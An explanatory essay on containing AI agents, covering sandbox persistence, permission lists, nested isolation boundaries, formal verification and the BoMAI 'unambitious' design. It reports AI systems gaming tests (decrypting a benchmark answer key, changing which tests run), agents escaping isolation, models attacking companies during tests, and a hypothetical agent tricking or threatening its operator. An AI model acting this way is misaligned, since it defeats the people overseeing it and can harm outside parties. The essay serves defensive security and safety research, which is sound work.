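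If the checkpoint is clean, restoring it before every run gives the same protection as building a new machine and takes about 1% of the set-up time. Keeping a machine for 200 runs saves only another three hours of set-up a day, worth about 30 cents, but exposes about 90 times as many runs.

Secrets accumulate on a durable machine in the same way. One run may leave a token in a settings file, and another may leave a copy of a customer's records. An intruder could collect all of it, whereas if each run had a separate machine, the intruder would find only what one run had left. Fly.io's Connectors reduce this risk by keeping the credentials for outside services off the machine, but they can't remove a password that the agent has written into a file. *Everyone says computers now* acknowledges that a Sprite can contact any outside destination unless its owner restricts it, so an intruder could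 easily send the secrets out.

Deleting a sandbox may not delete the secrets in it. Vercel's *Persistence* explains that when a customer deletes a sandbox, its snapshots survive by default because other sandboxes may have started from them. The snapshots remain until the customer deletes them separately or they expire, by default 30 days after their last use. A developer who deletes a sandbox because it contains a leaked key could therefore leave a copy of the key in a snapshot and keep paying to store it.

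### Whether other providers followed

Other providers have moved in Fly.io's direction, though not as far as Mackey's slogan suggests. Vercel made the clearest change. Its sandboxes used to discard their files when they stopped, but now save them by default. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely. In April 2026, Cloudflare announced snapshots that let a sandbox sleep and resume with its files and installed packages.

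Most of these changes preserve files, or sometimes running programs, but not the machine itself. A Vercel sandbox has a permanent name, but each time it resumes, Vercel starts a new disposable virtual machine from the saved files. The new machine makes little difference to an intruder, because a hidden program saved with the files will still be on it.

AWS's new microVMs for AI-written code keep their memory and files while suspended, but each can last no more than eight hours, including time suspended. AWS starts each one from a snapshot of an environment it has already set up, so customers avoid the repeated installation that Mackey complained about even though the machines are temporary.

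In its documentation, Vercel recommends persistent sandboxes for long jobs and environments a developer returns to, and non-persistent ones for single tasks such as an automated test. The developer's test repair could use either. If the agent works on her project every day, keeping the files between runs saves her from repeating the set-up. Restoring a clean checkpoint would also avoid the set-up, without keeping whatever the last run left behind.

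## Do the two approaches still work as agents become more capable?

Low-overhead checkpoints work well against an agent that breaks things by accident. Better models should have fewer such accidents, but other failures may replace them. Anthropic reports that its more capable models misread situations and make obvious errors less often than its less capable ones, but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For example, one model identified the benchmark it was taking and started decrypting the answer key.

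Anthropic gives examples but no rates, so it is hard to say how fast this is happening. The direction still matters, because a reset repairs accidents much better than it deals with an agent that has escaped its environment.

### Rules and foresight

A list of forbidden actions protects only against dangers that its writer thought of. Suppose the developer forbids her agent to edit the test it is supposed to pass. A weak agent that can't repair the program gives up, but a stronger one may change the settings that determine which tests run.

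Assumptions about what a model can't do also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could work with, so Anthropic built software that periodically cleared the text. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the clearing became useless. An outdated assumption about security could do more harm by exposing an account, which is why Anthropic didn't rely only on access tokens with narrow permissions.

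The usual reply is to use fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying everything that isn't explicitly permitted. This takes less foresight than listing what to block, because an egress rule that permits one website blocks all others, including those the developer has never heard of.

She still has to understand what each permission allows, as Cowork's designers learned when files leaked through an approved service, and also what permissions allow in combination. A list of *n* permissions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Nearly all of these pairs are harmless and nobody will check each one, but a more capable agent is more likely to come across a harmful one. Default denial therefore needs little foresight only while the list is short.

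What a permission allows can also change after a user grants it. A tool on the user's own laptop stays the same until the user updates it, but a tool on another company's server can change at any time. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious one can do little harm.

Training a model to resist bad instructions doesn't require a list, but it changes only what the model tends to do. On a benchmark of planted instructions, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt between them, the success rate rose to 5% or 6%. An attacker with a capable agent can make 100 attempts very cheaply.

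### The boundary that both approaches share

A developer who relies on a disposable machine avoids much of this difficulty, because she doesn't have to predict what the agent will do inside it. She still has to trust the machine's boundary, just as a developer who relies on restrictions has to trust the operating system sandbox or proxy that enforces them. Sandboxes and proxies are programs, and a flaw in one can make every rule it enforces ineffective.

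AI models now find such flaws in large numbers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Neither claim is specifically about isolation boundaries, which tend to be smaller and better tested than other programs. Anthropic's hypervisors and gVisor have held up so far, but mostly against weaker models than the ones they will have to contain next.

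One defense is to give the agent less to attack, as Firecracker does by leaving out most of the devices that QEMU emulates. *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* (Nagarajan and Sood, 2014) cites a comparison of two versions of the Apache web server. The version with the larger attack surface, meaning more places where an outsider can get something in or out, had more vulnerabilities, even allowing for its size. Two versions of one program are thin evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because nobody can exploit a device that isn't there. But agents need some of these devices. An agent that trains AI models, for example, needs a graphics processor. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) singled out graphics processors as a risk, since at the time they shared memory with the host and lacked the protections of ordinary processors.

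Another defense is to put one boundary inside another. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each of two boundaries, and those chances are independent. It then has a 0.01% chance of getting through both. If a more capable agent has a 10% chance against each, its chance of getting through both is 1%. That is a hundredfold increase, compared with a tenfold increase for a single boundary, but the agent is still only a tenth as likely to get through two boundaries as one.

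Two boundaries help much less if they share a weakness. If there were also a 0.1% chance of a flaw that opened both at once, perhaps in the processor underneath them, the original 0.01% would rise to about 0.11%.

Extra layers also give people more time to respond. Babcock and colleagues propose putting alarms in the outer layers, so that an agent that breaks through the inner one is detected before it gets any further, but someone still has to act on the alarm. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents had been outside their isolation for days before an alert led the company to stop the tests.

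Some failures don't show that agents have become too capable to contain. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The Claude models that attacked real companies during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached them through an open internet connection, without breaking through any barrier.

### What a proof can settle

Small interfaces and extra layers become less reliable as agents get better at attacking them, but a correct proof does not. For example, if a program has been proved not to crash on any input, even a more capable agent can't find an input that crashes it.

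Formal verification means stating precisely what a program must do and then writing a computer-checkable proof that it does. This used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published Claude's proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Such a test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are about 10²⁴¹ that are just 100 bytes long. The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements that no input up to a set size would cause a crash. Claude then proved these statements for the compiled code, which is the instructions the processor runs.

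OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. A proof checker can process all of this, which is far more than a person could read. During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library.

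The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives its limits, which leave a good deal outside:

| What the no-crash proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, each with a fuzz test | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
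| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The same libraries compiled for other processors |
| A mathematical model of the processor and Linux | Faults in real hardware or in the real Linux kernel |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Whether the library leaks data or does something harmful |

The tampered library from the test repair could steal the developer's keys without crashing, so proving that an isolation boundary never crashes would not be nearly enough. She would want proof that no program inside can read or change anything outside except through named channels. Claude can prove more than the absence of crashes when somebody supplies a precise standard. For example, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published specification.

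But a proof can't show whether the designers specified the right thing. Before the Cowork leak, Anthropic's engineers could have proved that their proxy sent traffic only to approved destinations, and the files would still have leaked. Verification removes the risk that a program departs from its specification, but designers still face Saltzer and Schroeder's problem of anticipating every threat when they write the specification.

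### Lifetime and time to harm

A flaw in a server matters less if the server won't exist for long. In the early 2000s, Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University began developing self-cleansing intrusion tolerance. They assumed that some attacks would succeed, so they designed it to limit how long an intruder could stay.

The system runs several virtual copies of a server, for example five online and three offline. Each copy goes offline on a schedule, so the defender doesn't have to notice an intrusion or know how the attack works. Another copy takes over the work while the software destroys the old one, loads a clean image and later puts the new copy online. *Proactively Managing Security Risk* (Verma, Huang and Sood, 2007) measures risk by exposure time, which is how long a server is open to the internet.

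Exposure times could be very short. Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable* reported in 2008 that a demonstration server, which looked up internet addresses, went offline for cleansing every 45 seconds. *Single use server system* (Arsenault, Huang and Sood, 2010), a patent, takes this approach to its limit with virtual servers that each handle one request and are then discarded. A sandbox that is deleted after running one agent's task works in nearly the same way.

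The case for this approach rested on how slowly people discovered intrusions. Nagarajan and Sood cite an industry report that put the average time from break-in to discovery at more than 34 days. A server with a four-hour exposure time would be rebuilt 204 times in that period. However, some intruders may have taken everything they wanted in the first hour. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist, objected in the Dark Reading article that attacks take milliseconds, not days, and that the scheme replaces one vulnerable server with another.

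How much a reset helps depends on two times. Let *L* be the environment's lifetime and *h* the time that the harm takes once it starts. Suppose it starts at a random moment. If *h* is longer than *L*, the reset always interrupts it. Otherwise, the share of attempts that finish before the reset is

1 − *h*/*L*.

The calculation matters for harm outside the environment, since a reset can undo harm inside it however fast it was. Here are three cases, the first with an invented database of one terabyte that leaks at ten megabytes a second:

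| Harm | Time it takes | Environment's lifetime | Share that finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole database | 28 hours | 4 hours | None |
| A deletion like the one at PocketOS | 9 seconds | 4 hours | 99.9% |
| The same deletion | 9 seconds | 45 seconds | 80% |

Even in the first case, the thief could steal up to 144 gigabytes, about a seventh of the data. To interrupt every nine-second deletion, the owner would have to destroy the environment within nine seconds of creating it, before most agents could finish installing a project's packages.

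The lifetime also has a lower limit. Verma and colleagues point out that a server has to last at least as long as its longest transaction, and that shorter exposure times reduce the work it can do. In 2008 Sood considered the method suitable for web pages but not for streaming video or transferring files. For an agent, the transaction is the whole task. More capable agents can take on longer tasks, which raises the minimum lifetime. They can also work faster, which shortens the time a harmful action takes.

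Another difference is that an intruder has to break in again after every rebuild, whereas an agent's owner starts it again in the new environment. In one of Nagarajan and Sood's experiments, a rebuild that took 44 seconds delayed the attacker by an extra 166 seconds. They also suggest alternating between different programs, such as the web servers Apache and Nginx, so that an attack on one copy won't work on the next. But an agent that misunderstood its owner's instructions the first time will probably misunderstand them again unless she changes the instructions or the model.

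The owner can also slow the harm. Railway does this by waiting 48 hours before making a deletion final, and the agent can still take as long as it needs to finish its task.

### Wider access

An agent is easiest to contain when it has very little access, but owners give capable agents more access. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive.

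Its reasoning is that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown, and leaving capable agents unused now means giving up more. Expected loss can still rise when failures become less likely. The $1 million database in the earlier example added $100 per run to the expected loss. If a better model cuts the probability from 0.01% to 0.001% but its owner lets it reach systems worth $100 million, that figure rises to $1,000.

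In April 2026, Anthropic decided against releasing Claude Mythos Preview widely because it judged the model's blast radius too high. It expected to release models of similar ability more broadly once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

As agents get wider access, more ends up outside the part of the system that the owner can throw away. Longer tasks build up state that the owner wants to keep, and memory carries over between sessions. Anthropic's Managed Agents can now work in several environments at once, which earlier Claude models couldn't do, and one agent can hand an environment to another. A shared environment may contain leftovers from every agent that used it. If one agent was compromised, the owner has to find every environment it touched.

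Restrictions loosen more obviously, as the list of permissions grows and the number of possible permission combinations grows faster. People also become less useful as a safeguard. Anthropic expects users to find it harder to notice when an agent goes off course as its commands become more ambitious.

Permissions don't have to keep widening, because an owner can grant broad access for one task and withdraw it an hour later. Least privilege is the first of Bengio and colleagues' ten principles for managing agents. But Anthropic, which understands the risks better than most companies, still widened Claude's access because doing so was useful. Other companies will probably do the same with less care.

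### Requirements for much stronger systems

Researchers were designing containers for stronger systems well before today's agents existed. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability or better across most kinds of task. Developers would need to test such a system to find out whether it was safe, but the tests might not be safe either. They proposed six requirements for a container:

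| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Blocking the internet, but also radio signals and files left over from earlier tests |
| Trustworthy logs | Keeping the system from altering the records of what it did |
| Reliable checks | Alarms that stop the system and that it can neither remove nor examine closely |
| Reproducibility | Getting the same behavior again from the same inputs |
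| Secure reset | Returning the hardware to a pristine state after each test |
| Test isolation | Keeping simultaneous tests from communicating |

They thought a container needed both restriction (blocked channels) and disposability (a secure reset). They also set a stricter standard for the reset than most sandbox providers do. Hardware devices contain firmware, which is software that survives a disk wipe. A system that could rewrite the firmware might survive the reset, so it must never get that access. Isolating tests has turned out to be just as hard, as OpenAI found with its agents' message board.

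The proposal assumes that developers can treat the system's operation as deterministic steps, which always give the same result from the same inputs. An agent that uses live websites doesn't meet that condition, because the websites change. The container also has to hold a system whose abilities nobody has measured yet. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they thought developers could build it from existing techniques and a few new parts.

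Some of the weak points they identified are outside the container's software. Certain patterns of computation can cause errors in memory chips. They also suggested that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted system shouldn't hold two-way conversations with its operators, because people can be persuaded.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) classes containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it interferes with the work. Light measures are about as much trouble as adopting a new software library, and the paper considers them enough for the research of 2016. Heavy measures might limit a system to answering a few multiple-choice questions, which would make it much less useful. Designers of heavy containment have to assume that a superintelligent system can use any exploit that seems theoretically possible. By that standard, the microVMs and egress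 rules in commercial sandboxes are light containment, or medium at most.

*A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) objects that this research presupposes an AGI that sets itself against everyone else. The objection is a fair one against heavy containment, which is hard to justify for a system that isn't trying to get out. It is weaker against trustworthy logs and clean resets, which are just as useful when a system is faulty rather than hostile.

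### An agent whose goals end with the episode

An alternative to stronger containment is to design an agent that gains nothing by escaping. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe such a design for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. They worried that a sufficiently capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever provides the reward and of anyone who might interfere.

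BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

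BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the expected total reward of the current episode,

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ,

where m is the number of steps, and gives no weight to later episodes. Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI earns 0.6 at each, for a total of 6. If it persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step, it gets 2.4. Whatever the operator then does for it outside comes too late to add anything, so BoMAI has no reason to seek influence there.

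BoMAI keeps what it learns from one episode to the next, so it doesn't meet Lampson's requirement that a confined program be memoryless. However, it chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.

BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could learn a theory that fits all its experience but is wrong in a dangerous way. Because the number the operator enters has always matched the number the computer stores, BoMAI might conclude that its reward is the stored number. It could then predict a higher reward from tricking the operator into having somebody alter that number after the episode.

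Cohen and colleagues address this through the agent's starting beliefs. They assume that a theory in which outside events affect the current episode's reward needs extra memory to keep track of those events. So they give each theory a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where l is the number of memory cells it needs during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a theory that needs ten more cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If both theories predict everything equally well, later evidence never changes that ratio.

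They call a theory benign if this episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on benign theories approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

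The proofs assume that no information leaves the room while the door is shut. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, which is a lot to assume about a machine running a very capable agent, although the design does specify a formally verified operating system. A less certain assumption is that modeling the room and the world outside takes more memory than modeling the room alone. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) compared ten simulated tasks and found that successful agents generally used larger networks for larger environments. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, and the comparison didn't test the memory assumption itself.

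The guarantee also applies only in the long run and doesn't specify when BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

Even a working BoMAI would have an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the errors and adjust the system. That is reasonable for a mathematical argument, but less so for a drug or a program that people start using before they find the fault. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act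 outside only through him, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left.

The sealed room also rules out most of what people want from agents. The developer inside could type in error messages and get suggested repairs to her program, but BoMAI couldn't download the missing library or run the test itself.
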